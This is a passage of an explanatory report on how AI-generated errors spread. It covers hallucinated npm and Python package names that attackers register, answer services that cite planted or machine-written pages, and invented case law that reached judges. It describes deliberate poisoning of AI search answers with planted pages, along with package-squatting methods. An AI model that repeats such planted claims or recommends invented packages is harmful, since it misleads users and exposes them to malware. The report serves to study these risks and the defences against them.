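Other unregistered names drew far more traffic. Aikido registered 128 of them, which collected 121,539 downloads in seven months. Three names accounted for 79% of the total. One of the three, depcruise, is a real command that comes with a package called dependency-cruiser. If someone runs it through npx without having installed that package, npx looks for a package called depcruise instead, and people can make this mistake without using a language model.

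An earlier case gives better evidence that people or programs act on invented names. In 2024 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, according to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*, another Aikido article. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

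### How often models invent package names

In the best-known measurement, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) gave programming tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten reruns and 39% in none. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking the model the same questions.

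Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one such name. The rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is rough. Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, whereas Churilov took names only from the installation commands and import statements in the answers. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

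Small models can invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named across four programming languages. Churilov did not test the largest models on sale in 2026 or agents that can search a registry before they answer.

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a second model may well repeat the first one's mistake. However, when Spracklen and colleagues directly asked four models whether a given name was a valid Python package, three recognised their own inventions with an accuracy above 75%.

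By November 2026, people had registered packages under 25 of the 2,282 distinct invented names that Churilov collected, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Researchers such as Eriksen also register invented names to protect others, so a registration alone does not indicate an attack.

### Why existence is not authenticity

A registry lookup shows whether a package with a given name exists, but not whether it is the tool the instruction meant or comes from the people the user supposes. The lookup for react-codeshift failed on 13 January and succeeded on 14 January, although nobody had changed the skill files. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call reliance on such lookups an "illusion of verification". An attacker who registers the name can also write convincing documentation and set up a matching repository, which may mislead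 even a careful developer.

npm does reject new names that are very similar to existing ones, but it accepted react-codeshift. With a forged copy of jscodeshift, a suspicious user could at least compare it with the original. There was never an original react-codeshift, so no upload under that name could be authentic.

The same problem affects the measurements. Spracklen and colleagues counted a name as invented if it wasn't on a list of registered packages, so any invented name that somebody had already registered counted as real. Their rates are therefore lower bounds. Churilov compared when each package first appeared with when the model wrote its name. An installer or a skill directory could similarly compare a package's date with the date of the instruction to use it. The instruction to run react-codeshift was three months older than the package, which is a good reason to check the package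 before running it.

### What other checks establish

**Publisher identity** shows which account uploaded a package. npm makes this partly visible through scopes, which are name prefixes that each belong to one owner. Adobe's skill file uses the name `@react-spectrum/codemods`, and only accounts with the owner's permission can publish under `@react-spectrum`. If a model invents a package in that scope, the user gets an error and outsiders cannot exploit the name. But the user still has to know that the scope belongs to Adobe, and attackers can steal accounts. In November 2025, attackers took over an npm account and put malware into `@zapier/ai-actions-react`, a package in the software company Zapier's scope (GitLab, *Advisories for Npm/@Zapier/Ai-Actions-React package*, 2025).

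**Signed build records** show which source code and which build process produced a package. Three names come up here:

- SLSA is a framework that sets out what a build record should contain and grades how well the build process resists tampering.
- Sigstore is a set of free signing tools and services. It issues a short-lived certificate tied to an identity, such as an automated build on GitHub, and enters the signature in a public log.
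- npm provenance applies both to npm packages. It links a package to the repository, the commit and the build that it came from.

An attacker who has stolen only an npm login cannot produce a record that names the company's repository, so an installer that required one could reject the upload. But someone who registers an invented name can create a repository called react-codeshift, build the package there and get a valid record. The signature proves the package's origin but doesn't show whether the code is safe or whether the model's output referred to any real package.

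**Approved lists** show that somebody decided to allow a package. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs the installation scripts of a project's dependencies only if the project has allowed them, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced. This would do little against a malicious react-codeshift, because an attacker could put the harmful code in the package's main program, which npx also runs. The stricter `--no` option would have worked, because it makes npx refuse to download anything that is missing from the machine. The packages already installed then serve as the approved list. Many companies keep an internal registry for the same purpose, although Spracklen and colleagues warn that it is only as good as the company's methods for detecting malware. If a company automatically admits every package that exists, its list gives no more protection than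 a registry lookup.

**Waiting periods** show that a version has been public for a certain time. Since April 2026 pnpm, another installer for npm packages, has by default refused versions less than 24 hours old, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. npm added a similar setting in February but leaves it off by default. The delay gives scanners time to find malware, which helps most when attackers slip a bad update into a popular package that many people are watching, and less when they register an invented name that few people know. The skill files had pointed to react-codeshift for three months before anyone registered it, and an attacker could easily have waited one more day.

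## AI answer services that cite AI-written web pages

An AI answer service searches the web and writes a reply with links to the pages it used. Examples include Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), and ChatGPT when it searches the web. Some questions have no good page that answers them, and anyone can publish a page that seems to. If the pages a service finds are machine-written and wrong, the error reaches the reader with a citation attached.

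### From a question to a cited answer

Engineers call the usual method retrieval-augmented generation, because a language model generates the answer from texts that a search program has just retrieved. The details differ between services, but the main steps are:

1. The service turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search program, the retriever, looks for matching pages in an index of the web. It compares words, or it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
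3. The service cuts the pages into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question and keeps a handful.
4. A language model receives the question and these passages, with an instruction to base its answer on them.
5. The model writes the answer, and either the model or a separate program adds links to the pages.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

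cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower when the texts have less in common. A high score means a passage is about the question, but a false passage can score as high as a true one. Search engines therefore also use signs of a site's reputation, such as how many other sites link to it. These help when a reputable page competes with a dubious one.

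Suppose a service keeps the five best passages for each question. If somebody asks what a search engine is, the service has thousands of pages to choose from, and a single bad page will probably not be among the five. But if somebody asks about an event that one blogger made up, her page ranks first regardless of its reputation. The other four passages come from pages on the general subject, which don't contradict her.

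Google calls a subject with too little reliable information a data void. An invented event is nearly always a data void, because people don't write pages denying an event until someone has claimed it happened. A service that refused to answer when no passage closely matched the question would still answer questions about an invented event, because the page describing it would match closely.

### The update that never happened

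Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, describes one such error in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). In 2025 she asked Perplexity for the latest news about search, and it described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that Google had supposedly just released. A core update broadly changes how Google ranks pages, so the companies Ray works with can gain or lose many visitors.

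Ray knew at once that the answer was wrong. Google had stopped naming its core updates years earlier, and it already used the name "Perspectives" for a feature of its results pages. Perplexity had cited articles on two search marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-generated. When she wrote her account in spring 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews were still describing the effects of the update. When she pressed the model about it, its further answers seemed to indicate that there had been no such update.

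The chain probably had at least four links, running from the model that invented the update to an agency's blog, then to the retriever, the answering model, and the reader. Trust stopped being warranted at the first link, where the agency could have compared the article with Google's own announcements before publishing it but didn't. No later link included a check of whether the update had happened, and nothing in the article showed that the agency had skipped one.

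Ray thinks blogs also copied each other. She describes what she calls a working theory, in which one article contains an invented detail, automated publishing systems on other sites copy it, and further sites copy them, until the detail has several citations. Nobody has traced this update to a first article, the way Eriksen traced react-codeshift to a single commit. The two agencies could also have asked the same model the same question and received the same invented detail. In either case, Perplexity's two links led to the same error, and the second was not further evidence for it. Ray also relied on her own reading of the articles to judge that they were AI-generated.

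Ray was well placed to make it, but most people who ask about search updates are not. One of her clients had unsuspectingly sent her false information from an AI-generated agency blog. When Google did release a core update in March 2026, Ray found several machine-written articles that promised its "winners and losers" while the release was still under way, but named no sites that had won or lost. Data voids around news fill quickly because publishers can use language models to produce articles before the facts are known.

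### Two planted pages

In January 2026 Ray published an AI-generated article on her own blog about a Google core update that had not taken place. It included the detail that Google had "approved the update between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews presented the update as real, although her page was the only source for it. When asked about the pizza, it repeated that detail and connected it with real events of 2024, when Google's summaries had given wrong answers about pizza, including a recommendation to use glue to keep the cheese on. The true background makes the false claim look better researched, and the Writer agent in the financial chain did something similar when it brought in supply chain disruptions.

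ChatGPT's answer also repeated the update, but included a note that it did not match Google's official communications. Ray mentions that many people believe ChatGPT uses Google's search results. If it does, a person who gets the same answer from both services learns very little from the second. Ray deleted the article when she heard that feeds and copying programs had spread it to other sites.

She wondered whether her blog's good standing had made the test too easy. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran a similar test in February 2026 on a personal site with few visitors. As he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote an article that ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's services and ChatGPT were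 repeating the ranking. Claude did not accept it, according to Germain's BBC article, which Ray quotes.

Germain wrote the page himself, so his test covered only the later links of the trust chain, from the web page to the reader. Those links failed in the same way as with Ray's machine-written page.

Both tests were small. Each used one page and questions that closely matched it, and neither the reporter nor the consultant says how many times they asked or how many answers left out the false claim. But Kendra Pierre-Louis accidentally repeated part of the experiment while recording an interview with Germain. She searched for another topic he had made up, the best hula-hooping traffic police, and AI Overviews named a nonexistent Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland.

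Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* later published an article that ranked herself first, but the service she asked still named Germain. He suspects that by then more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which did so to say that it was false. If he is right, the article debunking the ranking helped keep it in place, because the service repeated the claim without saying that he had made it up.

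Other people plant pages for money. Germain cites a study, which he doesn't name, of questions about the best product in a category. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. He also found an answer about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how text from the web gets into language models. The disease supposedly comes from looking at screens and turns the eyelids pink. Her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium in early 2024 and then two preprints, papers released without peer review.

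The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April under the names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. The lead author's name means roughly "the lying loser". The paper reports a program that detects the disease with 92% accuracy and adds that this is impressive, "as this entire paper is made up". The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both list the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, and the first also thanks a professor with a laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

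It is unclear whether a language model wrote the preprints. One reference in the first preprint leads to a Medium account called "gptmanuscript", which suggests that a model may have written it but doesn't prove it.

In April 2024, AI chatbots began giving answers about a disease that scientists had invented, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT assessed whether users' symptoms matched it.

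The April answers most likely came from live web search. A model's training normally ends months before the public can use it, and in April only the blog posts and, for the last five days of the month, the first preprint were online. Osmanovic Thunström had planned the project around training data, in particular Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Answers from 2025 could have come from search, training or both.

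A retriever and a model may miss a paper's admission that it is false partly because of where the admission appears. In the first preprint, it is in the results section. The abstract contains no jokes, though a specialist would notice that its "blue light" has wavelengths of 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red. The second abstract mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. If a service selects the abstract as its passage, the model receives a medical claim without the disclaimer. It is not known which passages the chatbots received.

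The wording of the question mattered too. Some of the answers *Nature* collected came from questions containing the word "bixonimania", for which the team's own pages were almost the only match. Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing only the symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens. Many good pages cover pink eyelids, so the chatbots had other sources besides the team's pages.

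Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on the website nurse.org. Osmanovic Thunström says that the paper presented bixonimania as an emerging condition, and believes that this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. That is plausible, since the disease now had a peer-reviewed source, but nobody seems to have compared chatbots' answers from before and after the paper was published. It is also not known whether the three researchers found the preprints through an AI tool or cited papers they hadn't read, as people did long before chatbots.

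As the newsletter aicentral points out, *Cureus* retracted the paper after an inquiry from *Nature*, so the correction came from outside the chain. Preprints.org, which hosted the preprints, withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it, for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

A popular social media thread about the hoax wrongly claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral explains, that number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of any kind ChatGPT receives in a day.

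### How often services cite an AI-written encyclopedia

Planted pages show that an error can get through, but not how much machine-written text the services use in ordinary work. Researchers can measure some of it by counting citations of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. A language model writes Grokipedia's articles, so every citation of it is to machine-written text.

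In January 2026 the *Guardian* put more than a dozen questions to ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to the news site Dataconomy. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* gives two of the subjects: the British historian Richard Evans and the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell.

In a much larger count, Ahrefs, which sells search data, found Grokipedia in about 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, as *The Verge* reported in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million responses. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* confirms that both numbers come from the same set of prompts. In March, Law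 (2026) published a second Ahrefs count in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*. It covered Google's and Microsoft's services as well as ChatGPT.

| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responses that cite it (first count) | 263,000 | 2.9 million |
| Share of the 13.6 million prompts | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| Citations across several services (March 2026) | 356,200 | 24.9 million |
| Citations per page (March 2026) | 0.48 | 6.69 |
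| Estimated monthly page views from search (March 2026) | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion |

Grokipedia's overall share is small, but the *Guardian* found it cited far more often than 1.9% of the time. At that rate, 13 questions would produce about 0.25 Grokipedia citations on average, but the reporters counted nine. They asked about specific and disputed subjects, not a random sample. *The Verge* likewise reported that AI tools tend to use Grokipedia for obscure or very specific factual questions. An average over millions of prompts is therefore a poor guide to the risk on a question with few good sources.

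The two Ahrefs counts can't show whether Grokipedia's share has since risen or fallen. Wikipedia led Grokipedia by 11 to 1 in the first and by 70 to 1 in the second, but the second includes AI Overviews, which cite Wikipedia heavily and Grokipedia rarely. Law does report that Grokipedia's traffic from search engines had dropped to half its peak by March.

Citation counts may also miss material that answers use without citing. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* states that the answers in the *Guardian*'s test took material from Grokipedia without listing it as a source. The other reports contradict this, at least for the nine citations.

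Many Grokipedia articles are presumably right, so citing one is not in itself an error, but its sources are somewhat worse than Wikipedia's. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations lead to sites that Wikipedia's editors have rated unreliable or banned, twice the share on English Wikipedia. To find these sites, a ChatGPT user would have to open the Grokipedia article cited in the answer and then check that article's own citations.

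Jim Yu, who runs the analytics company BrightEdge, told *The Verge* that AI answer services use Grokipedia mostly for harmless questions such as definitions. He said AI Overviews usually cite it as a supplement to several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among the first sources.

The other sources are more reassuring if they are independent. Dataconomy reports that many Grokipedia articles appear to be copies of Wikipedia's. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and found a median cosine similarity of 0.83. Mismatched pairs averaged about 0.62, and other web pages that rank for the same search terms scored about 0.61, so a shared subject alone does not explain the similarity. An answer that cites both encyclopedias may therefore rest on one source, as in circular reporting.

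### Whether retrievers favour machine-written text

In Law's figures, Wikipedia gets 1,615 times as many page views from search as Grokipedia, but only 70 times as many AI citations. Per page view from search, AI answer services therefore cite Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. One possible explanation is that retrievers prefer the style of a language model.

The figures don't show that the services prefer machine-written text. Per page, the services cite Wikipedia 14 times as often as Grokipedia, which suggests the opposite. The two sites also differ in age, article length and the number of sites that link to them, and any of these could affect the ranking. To isolate a preference, an experimenter would have to give a retriever pairs of texts with the same facts, one by a person and one by a model, on sites of equal standing, and see which it ranked higher. The planted pages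 are much weaker evidence than such a test would provide, but the services picked up both Germain's own prose and Ray's machine-written article within a day.

In a data void, even a retriever that was neutral about style would return mostly machine-written passages if machines had written most of the pages. Grokipedia had published 737,930 pages by March, almost 6,000 a day since its launch, and no group of human volunteers could match that pace on subjects few people care about.

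### What a citation establishes

A link under an answer records where the service found a claim, or at least where it reports finding it. This covers only the last part of the chain. The link to the agency blog in Perplexity's answer led to the page containing the claim about the update, but not to the model that wrote the page, because the page had no record of the model.

A reader who sees a link may assume that the page contains the claim, that its writer had evidence for it, and that the claim is true. Even the first assumption can be wrong, including when the claim is true. Ray cites a study in the *New York Times* in which 91% of AI Overviews were accurate, but in 56% of the accurate ones the linked pages did not fully support the answer. On these figures, only about 40% of all the answers were both accurate and fully supported by their links. With an earlier version of Google's model,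 37% of the accurate answers lacked full support, so the links had become less useful for checking.

Ray calculates tens of millions of errors an hour from the 9% of answers that are inaccurate. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But not every search produces an AI Overview, so the true number must be lower.

The *New York Times* figures mostly concern answers that were correct but poorly supported. The hot-dog ranking was false, but the linked page fully supported it. A program that compared each answer with its linked page would have approved both the hot-dog ranking and the "Perspectives" update. This comparison would not show whether the claims were true, because they came from those pages.

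### Readers who open the link

Readers can still open the cited page and judge it for themselves, but Germain believes few do. He points out that since AI Overviews appeared, the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by up to 70% for certain kinds of search. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* also mentions an unnamed study in which people clicked on fewer links when an AI Overview was present.

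Both observations are about clicks, which are an imperfect measure of checking. Before AI Overviews, people had to open a page to get an answer, so most of the lost visits were probably not attempts to verify anything. A better measure would be the share of readers who open a cited page after reading the answer, and the share of those who then change their minds. Still, the earlier visitors did see who had written the page. A visitor to Germain's site would have noticed that he owned the site that called him the world's best hot-dog eater.

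How much a reader gains from opening the link varies a great deal. Anyone who reads the bixonimania preprints as far as the acknowledgements can tell they are fake. A layperson who opened the agency blogs on the "Perspectives" update would have found no such clue, because the blogs looked like ordinary trade news and agreed with the answer. To check the claim, she would have had to look for Google's own announcement instead. A reader also might not find the claim on the linked page. Pierre-Louis told Germain that even when she follows a link, she often can't work out where the summary came from.

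### The companies' replies and possible gates

Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to poor results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in those cases. It also objected that hardly anyone would search for hot-dog-eating journalists. Germain reports that OpenAI and Google already knew of the problem and were working on it. Perplexity's chief executive responded to Ray's post about the "Perspectives" update by bringing his head of search into the discussion.

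Google has a point about the hot dogs, and its diagnosis fits the evidence, since the chatbots mentioned the invented disease last when they had other explanations to offer. But data voids also affect serious questions. New events, local businesses and specialist products all have few independent pages, and sellers have a reason to write the missing ones. Ray's objection is about time, since AI Overviews had been in use for about two years when Google gave this answer. More recently, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models repeated false claims circulating online both before and after it published fact checks of them, so adding a correct page evidently doesn't always help.

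Some test results suggest that Ray goes too far in arguing that the models most people use have no real means of telling a true claim from a frequently repeated one. Claude rejected the hot-dog ranking, ChatGPT detected that the pizza update did not match Google's communications, and further questions about the "Perspectives" update brought out doubts missing from the first answer. In the last two cases, the service could produce the relevant doubt but gave the claim anyway.

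The natural place for a verification gate is therefore between the retriever and the answering model, or just before the answer reaches the reader. Several rules are possible, and each has a gap:

- **No answer from a single page.** This would have stopped Ray's and Germain's pages on the first day. It would also block correct answers that have only one source, such as a small museum's opening hours, and it would have let the "Perspectives" update through, because that had two.
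- **Count only independent sources.** This deals with copies, but the service must first recognise them. Two blogs that rephrase one article share few sentences.
- **Ask whoever would know.** For a Google update, that means Google's announcements, and their silence is good evidence that nothing happened. Many questions have no such authority, and in a question about the best product the obvious authority is the seller.

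A retriever that detected machine-written pages could also rank them lower or warn about them. This might have worked against the agency blogs, but not against the hot-dog page, which Germain wrote himself.

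## Invented case law that passed through AI checkers to judges

Invented case law has reached judges, and in 2025 some of it got into their own orders, even though legal citations are easier to check than most claims on the web. A citation gives the name of the court decision and the volume and page where it appears, so anyone with access to a legal database can compare the citation with the decision itself.

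In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief (a written argument) full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers took the decisions straight from the chatbot, so there was no trust chain. A California lawyer later added a step by having other AI tools check ChatGPT's work.

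### Twenty-one invented quotations

In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), leasing agent Sylvia Noland appealed after losing a claim for unpaid wages and commissions. The judges found nothing new in the appeal and published their opinion only as a warning about the briefs her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had filed.

Mostafavi wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran the result through other AI tools to check for errors, and filed it without reading it. The opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, 21 of them invented. The reply brief contained many more.

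A few of the cited cases do not exist. Most do, but the quoted words do not appear in them. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* for a rule about repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but that decision does not mention the subject. It also quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the text.

Trust stopped being warranted at the first handoff, when ChatGPT's text went to other AI tools although nobody had compared its quotations with the cases. Mostafavi said he had relied on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, by Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, identifies the last three as the checkers, but the judges' opinion does not specify which tool did what. Mixon also writes that the tools amplified each other's fabrications, but the opinion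 contains no evidence of this. It also does not record what Mostafavi asked the checkers or what they replied, so they may have approved the quotations, or he may have overlooked a warning.

Without the text of *Schimmel*, the other tools could assess only how plausible the quotation sounded. Searching the cited decisions for the 23 quotations would have shown whether they were genuine and, at two minutes each, would have taken about 45 minutes.

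Noland's opponents did not look up the cases either. They answered her arguments on their merits and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain them. The judges had tried to find the cases themselves.

Mostafavi said he had not known that AI tools invent sources, and called the errors isolated. The court accepted that he had not meant to deceive, but held that a lawyer must personally read every authority he cites and cannot delegate that duty to any technology. It noted that the press had covered the problem for two years and that the State Bar of California had published guidance in November 2023. It found the appeal frivolous, fined him $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of the opinion and had a second copy sent to the State Bar.

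The court could have dismissed the appeal, but decided it on its merits because nothing suggested that Noland knew what her lawyer had done. She lost, and her opponents asked for their legal fees but were awarded none, partly because they had not alerted the court to the false quotations. That gives lawyers a financial reason to check the other side's citations.

### An order based on two cases that do not exist

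The California judges caught the inventions before ruling. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on them.

The husband had announced the divorce by public notice instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, who had moved to Texas. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused, in an order that cited two cases that do not exist. In the appeal, *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) traced both to a filing by the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch. That filing cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. Lynch also seems to have drafted the order, as winning lawyers often do for American judges.

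The two cases gained authority when they passed from Lynch's filing into the court's order, with no new evidence to support them. In the filing they were one side's argument, which the wife could dispute, but in the order they were the court's reasons for ruling against her. Either the judge or the wife's lawyer could have exposed them by looking them up, and the wife's side did so on appeal.

The wife's appeal might have failed without the invented cases, because she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. An appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law when there is no transcript, but the invented cases overturned that presumption. The appeal court vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most its rules allowed. Lynch's appeal brief had cited 15 cases, of which seven appear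 to be fictitious and four are real but irrelevant. She used one of the fictitious cases to support a request that the wife pay Lynch's fees.

Nobody established that AI was involved. Watkins suspected it but made no finding about "who (or what)" put the cases in the order. He noted that the share of bad citations, 73%, was consistent with a Stanford study in which general-purpose models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. This is weak evidence, because the study measured answers to legal questions, not citations in a brief. The opinion also doesn't mention any automated system that used the citations. If a model did invent the cases, people may have handled every later step.

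### Errors that began in judges' chambers

Two federal judges withdrew orders in the summer of 2025 after litigants pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Both judges later admitted that their staff had used AI.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote to the Senate that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research a 30 June decision in a securities case. The decision contained case quotations that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. FedScoop quotes the judge as saying the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure". Neals had banned AI only verbally, and has since put the ban in writing.

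Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi said a law clerk had used Perplexity to draft an order of 20 July from public documents in the case. The order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, reports that the order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, misidentified parties, quoted passages that are not in the law and attributed statements to fictitious people.

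Wingate's staff normally review every draft several times and run it through citation-checking tools, but this one went onto the court's public record before any of that. The tools would probably have caught the missing decision, but somebody would have had to compare the draft with the statute and the case file to find the invented passages and people. Neither judge reported that another automated system had used the AI's output.

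| Case | AI use | Automated consumer | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noland | Admitted by the lawyer | Yes, the AI tools used as checkers | The appeal court |
| Shahid | Suspected | None known | The wife's side |
| Neals's decision | Admitted by the judge | None known | Litigants |
| Wingate's order | Admitted by the judge | None known | Litigants |

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a federal appeal court vacated the preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order in the Mississippi dispute, and sent the case to a different judge. Dechert reports that Wingate's court had called the errors clerical and said they did not affect its reasoning. The appeal judges disagreed, and wrote that the lower court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the governing law. They also thought an observer might doubt that court's impartiality.

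Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who used ChatGPT for research and issued an order that cited two non-existent cases. He acknowledged this to a state investigator.

### Three checks and what they cost

A reader can check whether a cited case exists, whether the quotation appears in it, and whether the case supports the point. A program with a good database is suited to the first two checks, but the third needs a person to read the case.

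Checking whether a case exists costs almost nothing. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. A flagged case may still be real, because no database is complete. An invented case may also have the volume and page number of a real one, so the software has to compare names too. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation. This check would have exposed both cases in the trial court's order in Shahid, but it would have passed most of the citations in Noland.

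To check a quotation, a program needs the full text of the decision so it can search for the quoted words. The search has to allow for omissions, square brackets and line breaks, and the program can leave near matches for a person to check. This would have flagged all 21 of Mostafavi's invented quotations.

Checking whether a case supports the point takes the longest. A genuine quotation may come from a dissenting judge, or from a passage where the court summarises an argument it later rejects. A language model can help find the relevant passage, but a person still has to read it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation.

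A case can pass all three checks and still be bad law because a later court overturned it. Commercial services called citators track this, and the Free Law Project is building a free one.

The legal forms company LawDistrict has sorted 3,609 documented errors by type, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Invented cases made up 53%, false quotations 20% and misrepresented cases 26%. Two quick checks, that each cited case exists and that it contains the quoted words, could therefore catch nearly three quarters of the errors. But the sample contains only errors that somebody found, and misrepresented cases are the hardest to find, so their true share is probably higher.

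### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained 712 cases in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

A case gets into the database only if somebody notices the invented material, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. He finds decisions through referrals, searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Some entries rest on an inference that AI was involved, such as a British case of November 2025 for which he lists the AI tool as "implied". The total is therefore not an estimate of how many invented citations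 lawyers and litigants file.

Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

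Part of the decline may be due to cases being added to the database late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if Charlotin counts each decision by its date. But the database had only 712 cases near the end of 2025, so he must have added about 230 pre-2026 cases since then. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Judges may also have stopped writing about every invented citation they find, now that such citations are familiar.

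### How courts have responded

Courts have mainly enforced a duty that lawyers already had. In Noland the judges said there was nothing inherently wrong with using AI appropriately. They treated its output like the work of a clerk or an intern, which the responsible lawyer must check before filing. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court wrote this duty into its rules in May 2026, and filings must now include a statement verifying that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The statement reminds lawyers to check but doesn't prove that they did.

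Sanctions come after the error and vary widely. Legal Reader lists warnings, fines, suspensions and referrals to the bar for similar conduct, and cites LawDistrict's total of more than $1.15 million in recorded fines. In an Alabama case that the Noland judges cite, a federal court publicly reprimanded the lawyers and removed them from the case. Fines probably deter lawyers more than people who represent themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

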